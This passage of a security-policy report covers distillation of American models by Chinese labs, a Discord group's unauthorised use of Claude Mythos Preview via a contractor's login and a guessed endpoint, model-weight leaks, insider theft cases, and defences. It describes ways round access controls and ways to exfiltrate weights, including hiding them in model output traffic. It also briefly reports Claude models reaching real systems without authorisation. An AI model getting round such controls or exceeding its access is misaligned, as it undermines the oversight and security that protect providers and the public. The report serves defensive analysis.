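A provider has a stronger case for altering its answers when several independent signals connect a group of accounts. It can also protect its models openly by hiding their reasoning from everyone, but honest users then lose a useful check, and distillers still find prompts that extract the reasoning. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that would make answers less useful for distillation without making Claude worse for legitimate customers, but it hasn't explained how.

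### The companies' and Beijing's replies

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in July, saying they lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models appear after American ones (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). A short interval makes it unlikely that a laboratory built a whole model from its rival's latest answers. But the laboratory could still have used distillation in the final stage of training, especially if it can redirect its requests to a new model within a day, as Anthropic says MiniMax did.

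The ministry replied to the September advisory in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, accused the United States of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. It also described American companies' broad geographic restrictions as unfair terms that abuse their market position.

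Distillation has many lawful uses. Developers train small, cheap models on the answers of their own large ones. OpenAI sells tools that let customers do something similar, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. The agencies accept this and object to fraudulent accounts, evasion and large-scale extraction. The ministry's comparison is weaker on that point, because the ministry itself says that Chinese developers make their open models available to American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

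Critics also point to how American companies obtained their own training data. Fortune notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over about 500,000 books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral position, but it is not evidence about whether the Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts.

Chinese developers seem unsure how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of training data. Reuters found that some had asked China's industry ministry how to do so.

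### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do better on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, possibly because programming skill is easier to extract through distillation. But the same gap would appear if developers had prioritized commercially useful skills.

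CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't run these campaigns if they didn't work. That is reasonable evidence of some benefit, but not of a large one, because relays sell access so cheaply that even a modest improvement could justify the expense.

Delays at Chinese laboratories in late 2026 provide better evidence that answers from rival models are useful for training. Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.AI had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, and that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. But the reports come from unnamed sources, and a company behind schedule may prefer to blame its rivals. New American limits on renting chips abroad also threaten both companies' next models. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026),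 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that measures against distillation mainly affect the refinement of existing models, while a shortage of chips affects the much larger job of training a new one.

### Whether providers can stop it

Anthropic's figures are compatible with Qian's objection that laboratories are only a small part of the relay market. If each exchange is one request and its answer, the 640,000 exchanges a day that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba are as many as 1,280 programmers would produce by making 500 requests a day each. CNAS found that the leading seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had recorded more than 50,000 transactions. One relay, CloseAI, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, but this is an advertising claim, and a company may buy access for its programmers as well as for training.

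Uren draws a pessimistic conclusion from the same market. He argues that the relays have many kinds of paying customers, so they would survive even if every laboratory stopped buying, and a laboratory could return to them later. CloseAI lists the cost of bans among its ordinary business expenses. Uren thinks sellers will adapt to any measure short of switching a model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

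Uren is more hopeful about action against particular companies, since Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States, but doubts that Washington will risk its wider relationship with China. In June the administration held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

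The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot count against the strongest version of Uren's argument, because a provider can slow a laboratory without closing the market that serves it. A laboratory needs a steady supply of good answers for weeks, whereas a student needs only one working account. Moonshot's response fits Uren's prediction better. A Chinese-language version of the Reuters report, etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型* (2026), says that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models as data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to obtain.

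## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to organisations it had chosen and never offered it to the public, whereas the distillation campaigns mostly used models that any customer in a supported country could buy. A small online group says it was nevertheless using Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. The group gained access through the login of a member whose employer tested Anthropic's models.

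### The model and its intended users

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic restricted it because it is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

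Using Claude Mythos Preview took little expertise. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for vulnerabilities overnight and had working exploits by morning.

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. The intended users of Mythos Preview were 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of usage credit to help them fix their own software before attackers had a similar tool. It didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block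 their most dangerous answers.

Contractors also had access to Anthropic's models, though they were not on the list of partners. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models.

### How the group got in

Bloomberg first reported the unauthorised use on 21 April. The group responsible uses a private channel on the chat service Discord to collect information about unreleased AI models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that member's credentials.

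Besides the login, the group needed to know where Anthropic hosted the model. It worked this out from data stolen by others from Mercor, a company that recruits workers to produce and check training data. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that theft to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. One criminal group had compromised the tool, and another, Lapsus$, used it to get into Mercor and reportedly took about four terabytes of data.

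The stolen data showed how Anthropic had named and located earlier models, and the group guessed that the new one followed the same pattern. An earlier lapse by Anthropic may also have helped. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had left details of the model in a publicly accessible database before the launch, so its existence was no longer secret.

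None of the reports identifies the contractor. Mercor was the source of the naming information, but that does not make it the member's employer.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Most of the published account comes from the group. Anthropic confirmed much less, as the table shows.

| Claim | Evidence given to Bloomberg | Anthropic's response in April |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders were using Mythos Preview | Screenshots and a live demonstration | It was investigating a report of this |
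| They got in through a vendor's environment | The source's word | It had found no sign of activity beyond that environment |
| They had access from 7 April | The group's word | No comment |
| They avoided cybersecurity tasks | The source's word | No comment |
| They could also use other unreleased models | The source's word | No comment |

The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access when it spoke to Bloomberg, but it can't show what the members had done with the model over the previous two weeks. They said they had given it simple tasks such as building websites, partly out of curiosity and partly because hacking requests might have alerted Anthropic. They had broken the rules, so they had a reason to describe their use as harmless. Only Anthropic or the vendor could check their account against the logs, and neither has published any.

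The reports disagree about when the access began. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) dates it to February, on the day of the model's debut. But the model debuted on 7 April, and the group told Bloomberg that its access began that day, according to *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (Tech Brew, 2026). *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) places the access "just days after" the release, but also cites reports that it began on the day of release. February is almost certainly a mistake, and 7 April is the best available date, though it relies on the group's own account.

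There is similar confusion about whether someone stole the contractor's credentials. The title of PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026) could suggest a theft. Like SiliconANGLE, The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the credentials belonged to a member of the group. The better-supported account is therefore that this member used the credentials or let friends use them, and that the only stolen material was Mercor's. It is still unclear whether the member handed over the login or connected the others in some other way.

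The distinction affects which defences would have worked. Measures that protect a password from thieves do little when its owner wants to share it.

### How long it lasted and how it came to light

The group had access for at least two weeks, from 7 April until 21 April, when Bloomberg reported that the group could still use the model. Anthropic has not said when it cut the group off. It could do so because the group, unlike an employee who takes a model's files, still depended on machines that Anthropic or its vendor controlled.

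As far as is known, Anthropic learned of the access from a reporter. *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who points out that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models. He also called the failure "entirely imaginable", since guessing an address is a standard hacking technique and the Mercor breach was public before the launch. Anthropic may have noticed something earlier and not disclosed it, but none of its statements suggests that.

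The group was discovered because it showed a reporter what it had done. Someone who wanted the model for espionage would have kept quiet, so the absence of other known cases is weak evidence that there were none. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, went further and told Fortune that if a random forum could reach the model, then "it's already been breached by China". The incident doesn't establish that, because a foreign intelligence service would also have needed a login that worked in the vendor's environment, and nobody has published evidence that one had it.

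Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it said each new organisation would first have to meet its security requirements, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) doesn't list them or mention the Discord group. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into one of three access tiers in a larger programme for security professionals. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the incident changed the rules for partners or contractors.

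### Permissions wider than the task

If the contractor's job had included testing Mythos Preview, the employer would presumably have supplied the model's address. The group had to guess the address, which suggests that nobody had assigned the member to the model and that the member's login gave access to it anyway. The claim about other unreleased models, if true, would support the same conclusion.

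A list of permitted models for each login would have prevented this. The server would have refused any model not on the list, so a correct guess would have produced an error message. The measure would have failed only if someone had unnecessarily added Mythos Preview to the member's list.

The main drawback is the administrative work. If a manager takes ten minutes each quarter to confirm what one user may open, reviewing 1,000 users takes about 670 hours a year. Glasswing's partners could manage this fairly easily because most of them need the same model for months. Evaluation firms would find it harder because their staff move between models, and a late approval can delay a test that Anthropic wants done before a launch.

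### An address in place of a named user

Once the group had a working login, it seems to have needed only the model's address. Leaving an address unpublished keeps strangers out only until one of them finds it. Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio told SiliconANGLE that the breach took "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

Anthropic could have made the address much harder to guess by including a long random string. Doing this after the Mercor breach would have taken almost no effort beyond asking the early partners to change a setting in their programs. But it would have worked only until someone who knew the string passed it on.

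The employer could more effectively prevent this by checking a named person at each login and tying the login to that person's device, for example with a physical security key. The contractor's friends could not then have logged in from their own computers. The contractor could still have typed requests for them or shared a screen, but that is slower and records every request under the contractor's name. People who know that their employer can trace each request to them are also less likely to show off to a chat group.

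Requiring named logins is awkward for much defensive work. A company that scans its software every night runs the model from a program, so a particular employee has to be responsible for the program's access key. Volunteers maintain many important open-source projects and may have no employer to vouch for them or manage their devices. A volunteer project might give up on a requirement that a large bank could meet within days.

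### Shared environments

Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* reports that the activity appeared linked to an external development platform rather than the systems behind Anthropic's public API. If so, monitoring built for the public API may not have covered the activity.

Anthropic's statement suggests that the boundary between the vendor's environment and Anthropic's core systems held. Within the vendor's environment, no comparable boundary seems to have separated the models a contractor was testing from those Anthropic was keeping secret. If each project had had its own environment, with credentials that worked only there, the member could have reached only the assigned models, even if the permission lists were wrong.

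Separation takes computing resources and engineers' time, and someone has to configure every new environment correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents later in the year in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured and connected them to the internet. The company called this partly a failure of operational security. As in April, when people got into a vendor's environment, Anthropic depended on settings that another company managed.

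Anthropic could instead host every test environment itself and let contractors log in, which would give it control of the settings and logs. This would suit paid contractors better than Glasswing's partners, who would have to upload their private source code to Anthropic's systems. Outside evaluators who are meant to judge Anthropic independently might also object to working entirely inside those systems.

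### No alert on unexpected use

The group avoided hacking requests, so it did not trigger the alarms most likely to cover a model like this one. A filter that looks for cyberattacks is not designed to stop someone building a website. But who was using Mythos Preview mattered as much as what they asked, and users' identities are easier to check in a restricted programme than in a public service.

On the public API, a provider has to infer resale from ambiguous signs, and many of the accounts it flags are lawful. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have compared each request with a list of approved users. A request from anyone else would mean either a leak or a mistake in the list, and both need attention. Anthropic would need only the account and the model's name for this check, not the prompts.

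Refused requests are also useful, because people guessing an address will often get it wrong first, and each wrong guess leaves an error in the log. Anthropic could also have set up a decoy address that followed its old naming pattern but led to no model, with an alert whenever anyone tried it. Honest users would set off some of these alerts by mistyping. If 1,000 users each did so twice a year and each alert took five minutes to check, checking them would take about 170 hours a year.

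These checks would miss a contractor who was properly approved for the model and lent the login to friends. To catch that, the vendor would have to compare usage with assigned work, perhaps weekly, and ask why someone paid to test the model's answers was building websites. Contractors might reasonably dislike that much supervision, and some tests do involve building websites, so a flagged session could be legitimate work.

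Monitoring the text of requests is more sensitive for Glasswing's partners, because their prompts may describe unpatched flaws in software that millions of people use. Anthropic could reduce this problem with its scheme for keeping activity records in the customer's own cloud storage. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the scheme as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

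Anthropic can search logs on a very large scale once it knows what to look for. After the incidents in which models reached the internet, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations where this had happened, all built by the same partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A search for use of Mythos Preview by unapproved accounts would be far simpler if the vendor's environment kept suitable logs.

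### How exposure grows with membership

Lindner thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak was therefore "bound to happen". A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk grows. If each of n users has the same yearly chance p of leaking access, and the users act independently, then:

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 50 organisations have 20 users each, and each user has a 0.1% chance of leaking access in a year. The chance that none of the 1,000 users leaks access is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. The next table gives the result for programmes of different sizes, and for users who are a tenth as likely to leak access.

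| Organisations, with 20 users each | Users | Chance of a leak at 0.1% per user | Chance of a leak at 0.01% per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 220 | 20% | 2% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 98% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The row for 200 organisations roughly matches the number Anthropic announced in June, and the company expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need such tools. To keep the yearly chance of a leak at 10% with 4,000 users, each user's chance would have to be about one in 38,000, which no training course or contract is likely to achieve.

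The 0.1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the rate. If it were right and the risk were spread evenly over the year, a programme of 1,000 users would have had about a one in 365 chance of a leak on its first day. The Discord group says it gained access that day, which suggests the risk is much higher around a launch. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's description of the model had effectively challenged people to gain access to it.

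Independence is also a weak assumption. Colleagues share software, managers and habits, so one faulty setting can expose all of them at once. In the extreme case, all 20 users at an organisation leak together or none do. Each user's chance of leaking is still 0.1%, but there are only 50 independent chances, so the probability of at least one leak falls to about 5%. Each leak then involves 20 users instead of one. For a given average risk, the real probability is probably between 5% and 63%.

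The calculation also leaves out contractors' employees. The known leak came through a member of the group who worked for a contractor, and a count of Glasswing's partners and their staff would not have included that person. Any estimate has to include evaluators, support staff and everyone else whose login gives access to the model.

The drawback of keeping the programme small is that organisations outside it have to wait to look for their own flaws. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical ones. In April the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reportedly still had no access. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the restriction only had to hold for a limited time. Over six months, the chance of a leak among the 1,000 users in the example is about 39%.

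A larger programme can still be safer than a smaller one if it finds leaks sooner. If each user has a 0.1% chance of leaking access in a year, a programme with 1,000 users has one leak a year on average. If each leak lasts two weeks, outsiders have the model for 14 days a year. A programme with 4,000 users averages four leaks a year, but if an alert ends each one within a day, outsiders have the model for only four days. Even one day may be too long for a model that can write a working exploit overnight, so quick alerts can't replace a permission check that refuses the first unauthorised request.

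## Insiders, early recipients and leaked model weights

Anthropic could cut off the Discord group, but a developer can't withdraw weights that it has already given to someone. People with permission to hold a model's weights have let them reach the public at least twice, with Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. It sent the weights to approved applicants, mostly researchers, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta could not stop the spread by shutting down one server.

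The leak was easy to recognise because the files carried the model's name, and a researcher with an official copy found that the leaked files matched it. The match suggests that Meta had given all recipients identical files, in which case nobody could tell from a leaked copy who had leaked it. Meta did not publicly name anyone.

Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted the LLaMA weights or tools for downloading them, and continued to give approved researchers access. By mid-March 2023 a programmer had run a compressed version of the model on an ordinary laptop. Stanford researchers, who had official access, had spent less than $600 retraining the smallest model to follow instructions. In July Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most companies to use it commercially, so few people would have needed a leaked copy.

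An anonymous user posted the second model on Hugging Face in late January 2024 as "miqu-1-70b", without explaining where it came from. Users noticed that it used Mistral's instruction format and that its answers and test scores resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through its own service. This informal model fingerprinting correctly suggested that Mistral had developed the model.

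Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the source of the leak, blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. He said the file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had built that model by retraining Llama 2 so that the company could start working with a few customers quickly. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the user might credit Mistral, but did not demand that the user delete the files. By then many people had copies, so a takedown would have achieved little.

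Developers of leading closed models now mostly give early customers only hosted access. Hosted access can still leak, as it did with Mythos Preview, but the provider can cut it off. The models have also grown. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA model took up 130 gigabytes. A 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few hobbyists could run it, but a rival laboratory or an intelligence agency could.

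### No confirmed theft of a leading closed model

As of early December 2026, no company had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, but thieves had taken smaller models. In October 2022, an intruder stole source code and image-generation models from NovelAI, a small American company, and the files spread online.

As with Mythos Preview, the lack of other known cases is only weak evidence that there were none. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu published the files, but a rival laboratory that had obtained stolen weights would keep quiet, and the owner would have to discover the copying from its own records. The two best-documented cases of alleged copying by AI companies' employees show how long this discovery can take, though neither is a proven theft of weights.

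### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors divided the trade secrets into seven categories, which covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, its systems of graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer.

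Ding's case was a theft of AI secrets rather than a leak of model access, because the files did not include a model. They could have helped a company build a supercomputer for training AI, but the company would still have needed chips and data, and would have had to train a model itself.

Accounts differ on how many documents were involved. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors told the jury about more than 500 files. The prosecutors may have presented only part of what they found in Ding's account. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that the government was turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China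 Espionage Trial* (2026).

### How Google missed the copying and then found it

Google monitored and logged certain transfers from its network. Ding copied text from the original files into a note-taking program on a work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to Google Cloud. Prosecutors say copying the text this way helped Ding avoid immediate detection. A system that tracks particular files can miss text pasted from them into a new document. The uploads may also have drawn less attention because Google engineers have many ordinary reasons to connect to Google Cloud.

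Ding's job required access to much of the material, so opening it would not have looked odd. The uploads averaged about three files a day. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and Ding later founded another start-up, Zhisuan. Ding did not tell Google about either.

On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China, and this time Google noticed. On 8 December, Ding told an investigator that the files were meant as evidence of work done at Google, and signed a statement that all copies were gone. Google did not yet know about the first account. The Justice Department says Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning on 26 December, so that download must have come after Ding signed the statement.

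On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing a month earlier. It suspended Ding's network access, locked the laptop remotely and searched the network history, which showed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google had held a record of the copying for up to 19 months without anyone looking at it. If it had searched Ding's whole history on 8 December, it could have acted three weeks sooner.

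Security camera footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. Google's security system raised an alert if someone's badge and network login appeared in different places, but a false badge record can still hide travel from anyone who checks only badge records.

### The verdict, the sentence and the appeals

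In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage charges required proof that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and overturned the seven espionage convictions on 20 August. Much of the evidence about the government, including an application to a state-sponsored talent programme, dated from late 2023, months after the main uploads had ended.

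The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, although the standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in compensation for the theft. The defence had asked for three months at home, arguing partly that Ding was the main carer for an eight-year-old son and would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company. Chhabria thought a sentence without prison would not deter others enough.

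The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing the remaining convictions.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors had said that Ding signed an agreement to give a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. Both statements could be true if the money never arrived, or if MiraclePlus does not count its affiliate's investment as its own.

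### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li was among the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Li copied confidential files from a work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. Li resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says Li renamed and compressed the files and deleted records of the copying.

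The complaint lists weights among the many trade secrets xAI protects but does not allege that Li took any, referring only to "cutting-edge AI technologies" related to Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the "entire code base". Source code contains the instructions for building and running a model, but a thief without the weights would still have to pay to train it.

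xAI found the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it allegedly happened, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. That was far quicker than Google's discovery, but Li had already left the company. xAI says that Li admitted the theft in writing with a lawyer present, then supplied passwords that did not include the one for the most important account.

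In September 2025 a judge ordered Li to hand over devices and accounts, and barred Li from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* reports that the FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room, and that Li invoked the constitutional right against self-incrimination. The allegations against Li remain unproven.

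xAI also sued OpenAI, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026, and again in June after xAI had amended it. Lin wrote in February that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient" to count as misappropriation, as Courthouse News reported. In June Lin found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)). The earlier order had also weakened xAI's position. It kept Li out of OpenAI, so xAI could not argue that Li had used its secrets there.

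Beck Reed Riden thinks even a stronger case would have been hard to prove, because outsiders can rarely tell whether stolen code shaped a rival's model. Stolen weights would probably be easier to recognise. If the thief offered the model to the public, the owner could compare its answers with the original's, as Mistral's users did informally with Miqu. Heavy retraining would make the comparison less reliable, and the owner couldn't make it at all if the thief used the model privately.

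### RAND's security levels

The standard guide to protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the company could probably stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
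| 2 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or a malicious insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same hackers on one of their state's top priorities | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the government's own security agencies.

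In 2025 the leading companies made only limited claims about how well they protected their weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it said it had adopted a security standard aimed at criminal groups and most other attackers. The standard did not cover the most capable states or what Anthropic called "sophisticated insiders", who included employees with standing access to systems that process weights and those who could request temporary access. These employees are the people best placed to copy a model, so the standard fell short of RAND's level 3 in an important respect.

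Google's safety framework recommended RAND's security level 2 for some dangerous abilities and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These were recommendations for the industry and do not show which level Google had reached. OpenAI's framework required stronger security for more capable models but did not use RAND's scale. Outsiders cannot check how these defences have changed since, because companies keep the details secret for good reason.

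### Fewer people, two approvals and encrypted memory

The simplest defence is to reduce the number of people who can copy the weights. If each employee with access independently has a 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year, cutting that number from 1,000 to 50 lowers the chance of at least one theft from about 63% to 5%.

Requiring a second person to approve each copy reduces the risk much further. Fifty employees can form 1,225 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of consisting of two thieves, so the chance that such a pair exists is about 0.12%. Anthropic included this kind of two-person approval in its 2025 standard.

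The calculation assumes that an honest approver always refuses a thief. Ding's colleague scanned someone else's badge, apparently as a favour, and a busy engineer might approve a colleague's request for the same reason. The approver therefore needs to know what is being copied, where it is going and why, and preferably should not work for the requester.

Special hardware can protect weights from the people who run the servers. Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk, but the computer has to decrypt them to use them, and an administrator could then read them from memory. In confidential computing, the processor keeps the data encrypted or sealed off from the rest of the machine while using it. The key's owner releases the decryption key only after the processor proves with a digital signature that it is running approved, unmodified software.

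This would suit a developer that places its weights in a cloud company's data centre, because the cloud company's staff could run the machines but not read the model. It protects less well against the developer's own engineers, who write the approved software and could include a way to extract the weights. In 2025 researchers broke several such systems by attaching cheap equipment to a server's memory. The attacks needed physical access, so data centres still need guards and cameras.

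### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a model's weights gives the defender an advantage. If a company limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold them, a thief needs a long time to get the whole file out. The time is the size in bits divided by the speed:

time = 8 × size in bytes ÷ bits per second

A terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second. The slower transfer gives security staff many chances to notice steady, unexplained traffic. Anthropic announced limits on outbound transfer speed in 2025.

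Compression weakens the defence by making the file smaller. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, but rounding it to four bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually keeps most of the model's ability. Miqu leaked in compressed form, and people still found it useful.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte, uncompressed | 250 gigabytes, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
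| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |

The company should therefore base its limit on the size of the smallest version of the model worth stealing. A thief could also split the file across several connections, so the limit has to apply to the total data leaving the protected servers.

A company that sells a model's answers can't disconnect the weights from the network, as it could if it only stored them. A thief who controlled the servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers sent to customers. A group of servers producing 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, would send out 40 kilobytes a second. If stolen data replaced every answer, a compressed model of about 250 gigabytes would leave in about 72 days, but customers would complain at once. If the thief used only 1%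 of the traffic to avoid notice, it would take about 20 years.

The provider loses this protection if it applies one limit to its whole service. With 100 such groups behind a single exit, 1% of the traffic would be enough to move the compressed model out in 72 days. Image-generation services are harder to protect because a 1-megabyte image holds as much data as 250,000 tokens. A provider could also rerun a sample of requests on separate machines to check that the model could have produced the answers customers received.

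The limits need exceptions because a developer sometimes has to send a new model to another data centre or a cloud partner and can't wait 93 days. Those fast routes are the obvious ones for an insider to misuse, so they need the two-person approval most. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and a pocket-sized disk can hold a terabyte.

Limits on outgoing data would not have hindered Ding either. Two thousand pages might take up 20 megabytes, which can be sent in under three minutes even at 1 megabit a second. The limits protect model weights because the files are huge, so companies need other controls for designs and code. The limits also don't prevent distillation, which uses answers that the provider itself sends out.

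### A different mark in each copy

A developer that must give weights to outsiders can mark each copy by changing a chosen set of weights in a different pattern for each recipient, by amounts too small to affect the model's answers. If a copy appeared online, the developer could tell from the pattern whose it was. Six yes-or-no changes are enough to tell 64 recipients apart, though a practical mark would use many more so that it survived some damage.

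Compression can erase such marks because it rounds the weights. A more robust method trains each copy to give an unusual answer to a secret question. The owner can then test a suspected copy without seeing its weights, but has to retrain their own model for every recipient. Two recipients who compared their copies might also find the differences and remove them.

Mensch described the leaked Miqu file as watermarked, but Mistral did not say whether the mark had identified the customer. A mark would normally identify only the organisation, which would then have to find the employee. Marking does not slow a leak. It mainly deters leaks, so recipients need to know that their copies carry marks, even if they don't know where. An employee who copies the original before the developer marks it avoids this defence.

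### The burden on research

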